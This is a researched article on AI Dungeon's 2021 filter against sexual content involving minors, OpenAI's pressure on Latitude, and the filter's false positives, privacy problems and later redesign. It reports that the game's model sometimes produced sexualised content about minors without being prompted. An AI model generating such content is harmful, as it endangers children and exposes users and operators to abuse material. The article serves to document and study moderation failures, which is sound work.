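# AI Dungeon's April 2021 content filter and OpenAI's role in it

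## What happened in April 2021 and how it was reported

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types an action and a language model, a program trained to continue text, writes what happens next. The game is made by Latitude, a small Utah company founded by brothers Nick and Alan Walton. On 26 April 2021, Latitude switched on a filter against sexual content involving minors without announcing it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company whose GPT-3 model wrote the game's stories, had pressed Latitude to act. The filter blocked innocent stories along with prohibited ones, Latitude's staff read private stories that it flagged, and many players left.

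### The game before the filter

Players start a session by choosing a genre. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) listed five: fantasy, mystery, apocalyptic, zombies and cyberpunk. The game then shows an opening passage, and the player types a response. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, an essay on the game's history, reproduces a session in which the player is a wizard who has just found an old book in some ruins. The player types "read the book", which the software rewrites as "You read the book" and passes to the model. The model returns a paragraph in which the wizard finds that the book is in a language no human could understand, and the player takes another turn.

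Unlike an ordinary adventure game, AI Dungeon has no scripted story, map or inventory. At each turn the software sends the model the player's new input, the last eight or so exchanges, and any facts the player has pinned so that they stay in the model's input. The model returns text that plausibly follows. A player who dislikes the result can edit it, undo it or ask for another. The player and the model therefore both write each story, and whoever runs the model receives a good part of it with every turn.

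Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, as a student at Brigham Young University. It ran on a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier language model, and gave players a list of mostly nonsensical options. In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 117 million in the small one. Walton rebuilt the game around the full model, which he fine-tuned, or trained further, on adventure stories from the website ChooseYourStory. He replaced the list of options with an open text box and put the new version online in December 2019. Every new session copied five gigabytes of model data from one server to another, and by the essay's account the bill reached $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game down, and fans helped him move the model to a file-sharing network so that players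 could run it on their own computers.

That escape route existed because GPT-2 was a file that anyone could copy. OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-3, its far larger 2020 model, through an API, a paid connection over which a customer sends text to the model and gets text back without holding a copy of it. Walton announced AI Dungeon's switch to GPT-3 in July 2020, in Latitude's *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*. He said it followed several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on AI Dungeon's own data. (The 50 Years essay puts the switch in June.) Latitude called the new model Dragon and kept it for paying subscribers, while free players got a weaker version of GPT-3 called Griffin. The stories became much more coherent, but Latitude no longer had its own copy of the model its whole product depended on.

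The audience was large for such a small company. About 100,000 people played in the first week after the December relaunch, and the total passed a million by February 2020. Later that year, TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern* reported over 2 million monthly active users and twelve full-time developers. These numbers mix players, downloads and monthly users, and most probably come from Latitude, so they are more useful for gauging scale than for making comparisons.

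Tom Simonite later reported in Wired that OpenAI had used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what its technology could do. The game was an early customer, but by 2021 it was one of many. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), published a month before the filter was introduced, reported more than 300 applications on the API and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day.

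Latitude knew that much of what players did with AI Dungeon was not suitable for children. The game had a "safe mode", on by default, but players who switched it off could get sexual, violent or profane stories, often labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). In February 2021, about two months before Latitude introduced the filter, Walton told Lindsay Bicknell of Utah Business that the company was looking for ways to constrain the model but did not have the answers yet. He said he preferred to help players avoid content they did not want and was "not necessarily trying to clamp down on things".

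### 26 and 27 April

Latitude launched the filter on a Monday without announcing it, and called it a "test system". Players who had been writing NSFW stories began to see the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say", which gave no reason and could have been mistaken for a technical fault. They compared notes on Reddit and Discord and speculated about censorship and privacy. According to Utah Business, they soon worked out that the error was triggered by stories involving minors and by one other category of sexual content. The definition Latitude gave the next day did not include that other category.

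Latitude published its explanation on Tuesday 27 April. It wrote that the test was meant to stop players from using the game to create child sexual abuse material. Its definition covered sexual exploitation and abuse, but also merely "suggestive" material, fantasy content and characters who only "appear to be minors". Such a broad definition makes sense as a policy but is harder to turn into software, because a program has to decide from a few lines of fiction how old a character seems to be and whether a scene is suggestive.

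In the post, Latitude also promised to "continue to support other NSFW content, including consensual adult content, violence, and profanity", as quoted by TechSpot (2021). Screen Rant (2021) quoted a passage in which the company said it was true to its founding principles of free thought and expression and had "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors. According to ActuIA, a French site that covers artificial intelligence, Latitude asked players to report inappropriate content to help improve the system. Latitude also disclosed that its staff reviewed what the system flagged, and this disclosure would cause more trouble than the rule itself.

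"We did not communicate this test to the Community in advance," Latitude wrote the next day, in a post quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. It conceded that this had caught players and the platform's own moderators off guard. Two years later, Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* went further: "We failed to communicate clearly with players what was going on and why." It also called the filter rushed and poorly executed, which the company had not conceded in the passages of the April post that the press quoted.

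The filter came out in the same week as an outsider's report on a security flaw in Latitude's systems. The outsider had used the flaw to access those systems between 15 and 19 April, according to Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability*. Players therefore learned within days that staff might read their stories and that an outsider had been able to read them. On 27 May, Latitude discovered that someone had posted around 100 clippings from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan, according to its *Taskup Data Incident*. The company traced them to a contractor working further down OpenAI's supply chain.

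### What each outlet added

Polygon, a games site, published an article by Cass Marshall on 28 April, the day after the post, under the headline "AI Dungeon's new filter for stories involving minors incenses fans". At that stage, the story was a dispute between a games company and its players.

For a Vice report published on 30 April, Gita Jackson talked to people on both sides of the dispute. Walton accepted that the filter had flagged some stories in error, and said that human moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. Three players described how they used the game and how the filter had affected them. One said that it had stopped the game from mentioning her character's children at all, and two said that they had used explicit stories as a kind of therapy. Jackson also quoted at length from a report by AetherDevSecOps, the pseudonymous outside researcher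 who had found the security flaw.

Only Walton vouched for the "very few cases", and he said Latitude reviewed flagged stories partly to check whether the filter had been right, which means reading some that broke no rule. The best-known statistic of the affair comes from the researcher, who estimated that about a third of stories were sexually explicit and about half were NSFW, a label that also covers violence and swearing. Vice reported this in its opening paragraph as roughly half of the game's content being "porn". The estimate supports only the lower figure, which is still one researcher's reading of data that nobody else has published.

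The Vice report mentions OpenAI only once, in a quotation from the researcher, so a reader would have thought the filter was Latitude's own idea. Simonite's article in Wired on 5 May, "It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker", reported that a new monitoring system had revealed the prohibited stories and that OpenAI had asked Latitude to take immediate action, and it included a statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ActuIA also wrote of pressure from OpenAI, without giving a source. Its article dates Latitude's post to "last Tuesday", so it may have run before Wired's, but other outlets picked up the Wired article.

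Wired reported OpenAI's account of the discovery. Latitude later said that it had become aware of such stories itself in early 2021 and had started the conversation with OpenAI. Futurism had already blurred this difference in May, when it retold Simonite's Wired report and wrote that Latitude had learned of the problem "last month", which would mean April.

TechSpot published on the same day as Wired and took Altman's statement from it. The rest of its article drew on public posts by angry players and on Latitude's own post, with no sign of an interview. TechSpot claimed, more bluntly than the other outlets had, that the trouble came less from people deliberately writing prohibited material than from the model producing it. It offered no evidence for which was more common. There is better evidence that the model could produce such material unprompted, because Screen Rant relayed similar reports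 from players and Latitude later conceded the point. Screen Rant differed from the other outlets on the filter's accuracy. Its writer judged from recent tests of the game that wrongly blocked stories "seem to be the exception", but did not say how many tests there had been or what they involved.

Bicknell's article for Utah Business is dated 22 June, the latest of the main reports, but its text indicates that she wrote it in mid-May, about three weeks after Latitude's post, which is why it doesn't mention the leak of 27 May. The article is especially useful for its February interview, which records what Walton thought about policing stories before OpenAI's demand became public. Bicknell had also played the game and found that, with safe mode off, a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon turned graphic. The article misleadingly describes Latitude as silent since the blog post. Latitude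 did not answer Bicknell's request for comment, but Walton had replied to Vice by 30 April and the company had explained its review practice on Discord.

Techdirt's later *Content Moderation Case Study*, written for people who moderate online content, contains a more consequential mistake. It says that the game ran on an older model for its first few months and that "content problems" began to develop only with GPT-3. The case study relies on Simonite's Wired article for much of its account, yet Simonite reported complaints from the game's first months, when GPT-2 was still generating the stories. TechSpot also reports sexual narratives in the game "from the beginning", although it dates the ones involving minors to the period after the switch. GPT-3 may well have made the problems worse, because it was more fluent and reached more people, but it did not start them. The date affects how one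 judges Latitude. Techdirt's chronology implies that the company faced a new problem that came with a new supplier, whereas by Wired's account players had been complaining about the game's content for more than a year before the April filter was introduced.

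## How OpenAI pressed Latitude to act

OpenAI could press Latitude because it sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let it read what players wrote and stop answering AI Dungeon's requests at any time. Latitude had no other supplier to turn to, and later called OpenAI its "exclusive provider" of language models at the time.

OpenAI had chosen this arrangement partly for the control it gave. In its June 2020 API announcement, updated that September, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing its models. Sales would help pay for research, most companies could not afford to run models of that size, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, since it could not take back a released model. OpenAI admitted customers through a private beta and reviewed every application before it went live. Its reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use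 it and what the customer planned to do about misuse. OpenAI said it would end access for uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, and for applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

Under that last condition, a customer could lose access to GPT-3 because of what its users did. AI Dungeon was especially exposed because it gave players an open text box, and OpenAI considered products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse". OpenAI suggested safeguards for such products, including content filters, active monitoring and limits on topics. Yet Tom Simonite reported in Wired that OpenAI required most customers to use its filters but exempted Latitude. This was probably because the filters, as Latitude described them, did not allow sex or fantasy violence, and adventure games usually involve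 fighting.

Even with the exemption, Latitude could not offer GPT-3 however it liked. In August 2020 people were using AI Dungeon to try out GPT-3, which most of them could not get directly from OpenAI. Walton (nickwalton00, 2020) warned them on Twitter that this was a poor test. When a player wrote a custom prompt, meaning their own opening passage, the game used GPT-2 to generate the text it added before the player's first turn. Walton said this was to prevent "backdoor access to the OpenAI API". He did not say whether OpenAI had asked for the measure, but it protected OpenAI's control over who could use its model.

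One subscriber replied that they had paid for the premium version to get GPT-3, and asked where Latitude had disclosed this. Walton answered that it affected very few requests, and he agreed to explain it in the game after another user suggested it. He also said that Latitude disabled certain tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, partly to make the output safer. Latitude was therefore already restricting the model's output eight months before the April filter.

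### Who raised the problem first

Simonite reported OpenAI's version in May 2021, in a passage that Techdirt reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI's new monitoring had found players typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children, and that the company wanted Latitude to deal with it at once. Altman said in a statement, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," and added that this was "not the future for AI that any of us want".

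Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, later gave a similar account in an essay for The New York Times, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that he discovered the problem in spring 2021 at a "prominent customer" with a text-based role-playing game. He does not name AI Dungeon, but the description fits. Unlike the Wired passage, his account says that users started some of these scenes and the model started others. He also cites an analysis in which more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". That figure is close to the outside researcher's estimate of about a third, but it may come from the same analysis, so it cannot be counted as independent confirmation.

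OpenAI had supplied the game with GPT-3 since the previous summer but noticed the misuse only in spring. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Adler co-wrote, partly explains the delay. OpenAI first built its detection around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content, and adapted the system as other kinds of misuse turned up.

Latitude gives a different account. It says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and that it "initiated conversations with OpenAI" about trust and safety. OpenAI then decided to change its content policy to prohibit such material, and Latitude says it agreed with the decision.

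Utah Business agrees with OpenAI that Latitude acted after OpenAI's team had shared their concerns. This adds little support, though, because Bicknell took Altman's statement from Wired and may have followed Wired's order of events too.

Both companies could be right, because they may have been looking at different stories. Until April, players could share their stories through a feature called Explore, where anyone, including Latitude, could read them. OpenAI monitored text passing through the API, which included stories that players had never shared. Latitude may have raised the published stories in a general discussion, and OpenAI may then have found many more and demanded action. Utah Business found Explore disabled in May, which is consistent with a problem in published stories.

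The evidence that Latitude raised the problem first is thin. It comes only from Latitude, in an account written two years later, when OpenAI was no longer its main supplier and the company was trying to win back players. In the February interview with Bicknell, Walton spoke about sexual content in general, and nothing she quotes refers to stories about children. He may have preferred not to raise the subject with a reporter. Adler mentions no warning from Latitude. Without dated messages between the companies, the order remains uncertain, but it matters less than OpenAI's insistence on a quick change, which both sides agree on.

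### Whether the stories already broke OpenAI's rules

Bicknell wrote that the content violated OpenAI's terms of service. But Latitude says OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit such content, which implies that no such rule existed when the stories first came up.

Adler's recollection supports Latitude on this point. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020. He said it had a list of uses that it banned or allowed only under conditions, many of them in the terms of service, and gave illegal surveillance as an example. Such rules cover what a product is for, so a text adventure could comply with them and still produce stories that OpenAI would not have approved.

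The history of OpenAI's published guidelines supports the same conclusion. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for 26 February 2021 about tools that generate posts for Twitter and Instagram, and one for 12 March that added detailed case-by-case requirements. The next entry, from August, concerns code. The first section called "Content guidelines" dates from 15 November 2021, more than six months after the April filter. If OpenAI changed its policy in the spring, as Latitude says, it did so outside this document, perhaps in direct messages to customers.

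Even so, OpenAI did not need a new rule to act. Its condition about insufficient guardrails had been public since at least September 2020, and it plainly covered a game whose players could generate sexual stories about children. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) also maintained that its policies had "always prohibited" uses that went against its Charter, the company's statement of principles. Wording that broad would let a supplier object to almost anything, and it gives a customer little idea of what is prohibited. Most likely, the stories already gave OpenAI grounds to cut Latitude off, and only the explicit ban was new. OpenAI came close to conceding the general problem in *Lessons learned*, where it admitted to having "taken longer to address some instances of misuse" for which it had no clear policies, though it named no customer.

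OpenAI could prohibit the stories, published or unpublished, even if they were legal, because rules of this kind work through contract. The policies examined in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) list forbidden content and allow the developer to limit a user's queries or ban the account. US criminal law is narrower, and it treats prose differently from pictures. The First Amendment leaves two types of pornography unprotected, obscenity and child pornography, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Obscenity and Indecency*. In the US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity*, the statute specifically about the sexual abuse of children, section 1466A, concerns "visual representations", which excludes stories made only of words. Such stories can still be obscene, because the department says written text can meet the Miller test,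 the Supreme Court's three-part standard for obscenity. Federal law prohibits distributing obscene material or producing it for distribution. It generally does not prohibit possessing it in private, although receiving it over the internet can be an offence. A published story therefore carried more legal risk than an unpublished one, but in either case a court would have had to judge the particular text.

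### The choice OpenAI gave Latitude

Latitude says OpenAI gave it the choice of building its own filter "in a very short time frame" or adopting OpenAI's. It does not say how many days it had, but it wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real". It chose to build its own filter and blames the deadline for the rushed result.

OpenAI's filter was a poor alternative because it was inaccurate as well as strict. Adler called the content filter he found on arrival "really, really inaccurate", though it was the best OpenAI had. The filter gave each output a confidence score and flagged those above a threshold. One of his first projects was to reset the thresholds so that the filter enforced the policy better and got in customers' way less. Altman was right that the decision to prohibit this material was easy, but recognising it in millions of lines of fiction without blocking everything around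 it was hard. OpenAI could not yet do this well itself, yet it expected a company with a dozen or so developers to do it in a hurry.

No source quotes an explicit threat to cut Latitude off, but OpenAI did cut off another customer that year. Jason Rohrer ran Project December, a service with a GPT-3 chatbot called Samantha. NDTV (2021) reported that OpenAI told him either to water the project down to prevent possible misuse or to close it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access in September. That was months after the April filter, so it doesn't show what OpenAI said to Latitude in the spring, but it makes Latitude's fear of being cut off look reasonable. Latitude also had far more to lose, because it had paying subscribers whose main benefit was the larger GPT-3 model.

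Latitude had accepted a rushed filter of its own to avoid OpenAI's stricter one. In May, however, Wired reported that, according to OpenAI, Latitude would now have to use OpenAI's filtering technology, which ended the exemption. Latitude's later account omits this change and presents the two filters as alternatives. But an August 2021 update from Latitude, quoted by Techdirt, confirms that OpenAI's filter was in use by then, as it refers to players "being blocked from playing when input triggers OpenAI's filter".

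OpenAI also influenced what Latitude told its players, if Latitude's account is accurate. Latitude wrote that it was slow to disclose the contractor leak of May 2021 partly because OpenAI at the time "required that all communications be approved by their team", and permission took longer than Latitude would have liked. Latitude blamed its own lawyers more, who had told it to wait until it had reported the leak to all the relevant European data protection authorities.

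Latitude does not say when this requirement began or whether it covered every announcement or only those that involved OpenAI. If it already applied in April, OpenAI would have had to approve the 27 April post, which might help explain why the first news reports contained so little about OpenAI's part. This is a guess. Latitude has never used the requirement as an excuse for what happened in April, and it took the blame itself when it apologised for failing to tell players what was going on.

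### OpenAI's rules since 2021

In April 2021, Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, but in November OpenAI banned that too. When it opened the API to developers without a waiting list that month, OpenAI published a list of forbidden content that included anything "meant to arouse sexual excitement", with an exception for sex education and wellness. It said its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Adler's essay, by contrast, says that the ban followed months of debate and that the team was worried about how strongly some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. He writes that the team had no tools to manage this attachment safely.

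OpenAI has since relaxed its position on erotic content for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults, and the usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 contain no general ban on it, though they prohibit sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. The rules on minors have become much more explicit. The policies forbid using OpenAI's services to sexualise anyone under 18, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) applies this to fiction as well. OpenAI bans the accounts of users who get the model to write stories that put minors in sexual situations. Where apparent child sexual abuse material is involved, it also reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

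According to the same document, if OpenAI sees a developer's users trying to generate child sexual abuse material, it notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban them. OpenAI bans the developer only if the pattern persists. In 2021, by contrast, Latitude had to impose a filter on all its players at short notice, under a policy that OpenAI had apparently only just settled.

Developers also have better tools for finding the users responsible. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI tells developers that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law, and recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stands for one user without revealing their name or email address. The identifier helps OpenAI give the developer more specific feedback about violations, and makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt the service for everyone else. OpenAI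 also offers a Moderation API, which checks text and images and has a separate category for sexual text about minors. A developer can use the result to block the text, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. In November 2021, OpenAI was still testing filters for specific categories with some of its customers.

Most of that guidance is advice, and OpenAI says the right safeguards depend on the product. OpenAI also now does its own checks after a product launches rather than before. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. A game like AI Dungeon could now launch without OpenAI first asking how open-ended it was.

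Developers using GPT-3 had to filter the output of a model that often produced disturbing text, and generate a new response when the first one failed. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI later took over much of this work by building safer behaviour into the models. But OpenAI has kept the power that worried Latitude. Under its current policies, it can withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Customers who think it has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI.

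## How the filter worked and why it failed

Before April 2021, AI Dungeon's main protection against unwanted content was safe mode. Latitude later acknowledged in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that players sometimes ran into uncomfortable scenes even with safe mode on, although Utah Business wrote that it kept everything the model generated to a PG level. Players could also switch it off, so it couldn't stop anyone who wanted prohibited material. Latitude had also disabled certain tokens by August 2020, but this only removes particular word fragments from the model's vocabulary.

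Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that the developer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and has to program every event. With a language model, he said, everything is possible from the start and the developer has to add constraints. The April filter was one such constraint, and it applied even to players who had turned safe mode off.

### One turn through the filter

According to Techdirt, Latitude wanted the April filter to stop players from steering the model towards prohibited content and to stop the model from generating it in reply. That means checking both the text sent to the model and the text it returned on each turn. If either failed the check, the player got only the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say" instead of the next paragraph of the story. The system could also flag the story for Latitude's staff to read, and the first version could ban the player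 automatically, even if the filter had made a mistake.

Latitude has admitted that it automatically banned some players who had done nothing wrong. It does not say how many flags led to a ban or how many players it banned. TechSpot reported in early May that human moderators had also banned users for deliberately creating prohibited stories.

It is less clear how the check itself worked. Latitude later called it only "a simple filter solution". Techdirt calls it a blocklist, or list of forbidden terms, and mentions "keyword searches" of private stories, but gives no source for either. In an April 2021 post quoted by Vice, Latitude referred to content "flagged by the model" and to reviewing it to improve the model. That sounds more like a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a text belongs to a category. Latitude may have used both, with a word list picking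 out passages for a classifier to score, or it may have used "model" loosely.

Players had to work out the rules from what the filter blocked. One complained to Vice about a "broken algorithm" that treated "unconnected words on the screen" as a sign of danger to a child.

### False positives and misses

The best-known example is a sentence that TechSpot gave as typical of what the filter would block: "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop." The age is the laptop's, and "turn on" means to switch it on. But a program would block the sentence if it only checked whether a passage contained both a number below 18 followed by "year-old" and a word or phrase that can have a sexual meaning.

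This is a reconstruction, and the filter may have been even cruder. According to Utah Business, mentioning an eight-year-old laptop was enough to trigger it. If so, the phrase "turn on" was irrelevant. Another player showed the filter reacting to the line "Did you find that stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy?", which contains an insult and the word "boy" but no age and nothing sexual.

Vice described two cases from a player called Kagamirin02. In one, the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word that can refer to sex but apparently didn't here. In the other, the player's character was a mother, and the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that Latitude was working on a way for players to report such errors.

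The mother's case is hard to explain if the filter required a clearly sexual word as well as a mention of a child. Either the filter required very little evidence of sexual content, or it also checked earlier parts of the story. If it checked earlier parts, a screenshot of the last line would not show everything that contributed to the flag.

None of this proves that the filter was a word list. Vice compared it to the algorithm that the blogging site Tumblr used to find pornography, which often flagged pictures of the cartoon cat Garfield. That algorithm made absurd mistakes even though it judged images instead of matching keywords.

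The filter also missed passages it should have flagged. Vice saw screenshots of some, and TechSpot reproduced a tweet from 1 May complaining that the model was still producing sexual content about children. Screen Rant reported that some players considered this an ongoing problem. The rule was about what a scene depicted, but the words in a scene were an unreliable guide to that, so the filter could flag permitted passages as well as miss prohibited ones.

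Neither Latitude nor OpenAI appears to have published an error rate for the filter. Latitude says false positives made it hard to create stories even for players who understood OpenAI's policy, while Screen Rant thought false positives were the exception. Screen Rant may have tried a later version of the filter, since it updated its article on 9 June and Techdirt says Latitude adjusted the filter after launch.

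Both impressions could also be accurate for the same version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one turn in a thousand broke the rule, and that the filter caught 90 percent of those turns and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest. A reviewer who tried the game for a few minutes would probably see no errors. But if the errors fell at random, a player who took fifty turns in an evening would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. About eleven of every twelve flags would also be wrong, because innocent turns far outnumber prohibited ones. These wrongful flags would matter a good deal when a flag could lead to a ban or to an employee reading the story.

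### Who wrote the prohibited text

Banning a player makes sense only if the player is responsible for the text, but in AI Dungeon the model wrote much of it. Utah Business observed that most of the game's explicit content came from the model. A player might prompt a scene, but the model supplied the detail and sometimes introduced sexual content unprompted.

The game's design made it easy to blame players for text the model had written. The software sent recent exchanges back to the model each turn, so a filter that checked the whole input would also check the paragraph the model had just written. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study claimed that suspensions happened this way, with players automatically banned for sending the model's own text back to it. Nobody has confirmed this, but it fits how the game worked and Latitude's admission that it banned some players for content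 they had not written. Players could undo a paragraph they did not want, though Latitude does not say whether that also cancelled a flag.

According to Screen Rant, some players argued that the prohibited content may have come from the human-written stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning, not from anything players typed later. This is plausible because fine-tuning makes a model more likely to continue a story the way its training stories do. If some of those stories sexualise minors, the model can do the same in a scene where the player has not asked for it.

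Latitude later confirmed that community members had found "unsafe data" in the fine-tuning texts, and admitted that it should have screened the texts better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but the new model still generated prohibited content. Latitude says it then found unsafe data in OpenAI's base model as well.

The first part of this admission is strong evidence, because it embarrasses Latitude and players had found the material independently. The part about OpenAI is weaker evidence. Latitude had access to GPT-3 only through the API, so it must have relied on either the model's output or what OpenAI told it, and it does not say which. The claim is still believable, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous amount of text from the web. How much each source contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require comparing how often the base and fine-tuned models produced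 such content from the same harmless openings, and neither company seems to have published that comparison.

Some players deliberately steered the model towards prohibited stories. But when the model introduced prohibited material itself, banning the player could not fix the problem. Only better training data or a check on the model's output would help.

### The August 2021 agreement

By the summer, OpenAI's stricter filter was also stopping stories that Latitude's own rules allowed. In a mid-August post that Techdirt quotes, Latitude announced a new agreement with OpenAI. Latitude's own models would handle the requests that triggered OpenAI's filter, so that players could carry on, and OpenAI's model would handle the rest as before. Latitude expected fewer incorrect flags and more freedom for players.

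The agreement separated what OpenAI would let its model write from what Latitude would let its players write. A consensual sex scene between adults might trigger OpenAI's filter without breaking Latitude's policy, and the player could now continue it on a different model. A false positive no longer ended the story, but Latitude acknowledged, according to Techdirt, that its own models were slower. Subscribers who were paying for GPT-3 could also get part of their story from another model.

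Latitude could offer this only because it now had models that did not depend on OpenAI. An undated roadmap from Latitude lists a new version of Griffin based on GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download and run. It is unclear from the roadmap whether this model took over the rerouted requests.

According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, most of the filter was removed in October 2021, and triggering what was left no longer had consequences for a player's account. Latitude gives no date for the end of the bans, so this is the best date available, though a fan wiki is not a strong source.

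### The Walls Approach

In 2022 Latitude announced a different system, the Walls Approach, which limits what the model can generate and does not punish players for reaching the limit. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* still refers players to the post that introduced the system, "Our Shift to the Walls Approach".

According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the model generates several possible responses to each input, and the filter checks them for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If one response fails, the game can deliver another without the player knowing. If the model cannot produce an acceptable response, the player sees a message that explains what happened and offers ways to continue. Latitude says that it does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for what they do in unpublished single-player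 stories.

Generating several responses makes false positives much less disruptive. If a filter wrongly rejected one response in a hundred, and its errors were independent, it would reject three acceptable responses in a row only once in a million turns. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the responses continue the same story, and something earlier in that story may well cause the filter to wrongly reject every one of them.

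Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* tells players who see the present filter's pop-up that they can press a button to continue if they think the filter has made a mistake. Pressing the button also sends the story anonymously for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. The company wrote in 2023 that players "rarely have issues" with its filters, but it gave no figures.

The old safe mode is also gone. Players now choose between three levels, Safe (the default), Moderate and Mature. The game sends the model's output to an outside company, Hive, whose software scores it. If the score doesn't meet the threshold for the player's chosen level, the game provides another response or tells the player that there was a problem. The separate filter for sexual content involving minors still applies, even at the Mature level.

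Players can also get a refusal that comes from neither system, in which the story text itself contains an apology and a statement that the model cannot continue. Latitude attributes this to the way some models were trained and says trying again usually fixes it. Other companies' decisions about content therefore still affect the game after its change of suppliers, although a refusal of this sort interrupts only one turn.

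Published content has separate and much more detailed rules. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* apply to everything players post publicly, including scenarios, adventures, comments and user names, and list material that nobody may publish. Private and unlisted stories are exempt from these rules, though the Walls Approach still covers them. Before a player can publish a scenario, an automated check rates it Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. Latitude acknowledges that this check makes mistakes too, and a player who disagrees with the rating can ask for a person to review it.

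## Who read private stories and why players objected

In spring 2021, at least three parties could read private AI Dungeon stories. Latitude's staff read stories that the April filter flagged, an outside researcher downloaded stories through a security flaw, and contractors labelled excerpts for OpenAI. When players protested in late April, they knew only about the staff and the researcher.

### Review by Latitude's staff

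Latitude said in its April post that it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. According to Vice, the company then said on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but that if it looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use. One flagged passage could therefore lead staff to read anything a player had written, including stories that the filter had let through.

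Walton said a Latitude developer read the stories. The company had 20 employees at the time, so the reader was probably someone who also built the game, not a trained moderator.

His assurance that review happened in "very few cases" is hard to test because Latitude does not seem to have published a count, but the number of stories gives some idea of the workload. The outside researcher found that players had created about 343,000 adventures in four days that April, or about 86,000 a day. If the filter had flagged one in a thousand (an invented rate), staff would have had about 86 stories to check every day, a tiny share of the total but still a lot of private fiction for a small company to read.

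Two years later, Latitude gave another reason, absent from the parts of the April post that the press quoted: "To remain compliant with OpenAI, we were required to manually moderate player stories." This is plausible, since OpenAI recommended active monitoring for open-ended products, but only Latitude says that OpenAI required people to read private stories. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that even before OpenAI's demand, Latitude staff had banned players who they learned had generated such content. The article does not explain how staff found out, and they may have seen it in published stories.

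### The security flaw

In late April, AetherDevSecOps published a long report on the flaw that exposed unpublished adventures going back to December 2019. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reproduces the report. The researcher found the flaw on 18 April, spent a few hours downloading stories and told Latitude on the 19th. Latitude said the researcher had access from 15 to 19 April, but it may have confused the dates of the download with those of the downloaded stories, which were from 15 to 18 April.

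The researcher had reported the same flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it. When it came back, the researcher decided that a private report was not enough and published the second report as "leverage", after Latitude had fixed the flaw again. Latitude says that it took too long to disclose the incident because it wanted complete findings, and that the researcher went public as a result. It also says that, to its knowledge, nobody else used the flaw. But the researcher reported that Latitude had no alerts for unusual traffic, so the company could have missed an earlier intruder.

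As part of the repair, Latitude switched off several features that shared the flaw, including the site's feedback form, in the same week that many players wanted to complain about the filter. The researcher thought players had no way of telling that their feedback was not getting through.

Before deleting the stories, the researcher searched them for sexual and other NSFW words. The count left out multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts, everything the model had written and any adventures beyond five per user. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs. An adventure counted as explicit if the player had typed a word that the researcher considered purely sexual. It counted as NSFW if the player had typed such a word or an NSFW word that could also have a non-sexual meaning. By this method, 31.4 percent of the adventures were explicit and 46.3 percent were NSFW.

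The method could count too many stories as explicit or too few. An adventure in the sample had about 21 player inputs on average, and a single listed word in any of them was enough to label the whole story, so a war story with one crude joke could count as explicit. But the word list was incomplete, and the count missed any scene in which the player typed something harmless and the model supplied the sexual detail. The researcher called the percentages lower bounds because the list was incomplete, but they may not be, given the possible overcounting.

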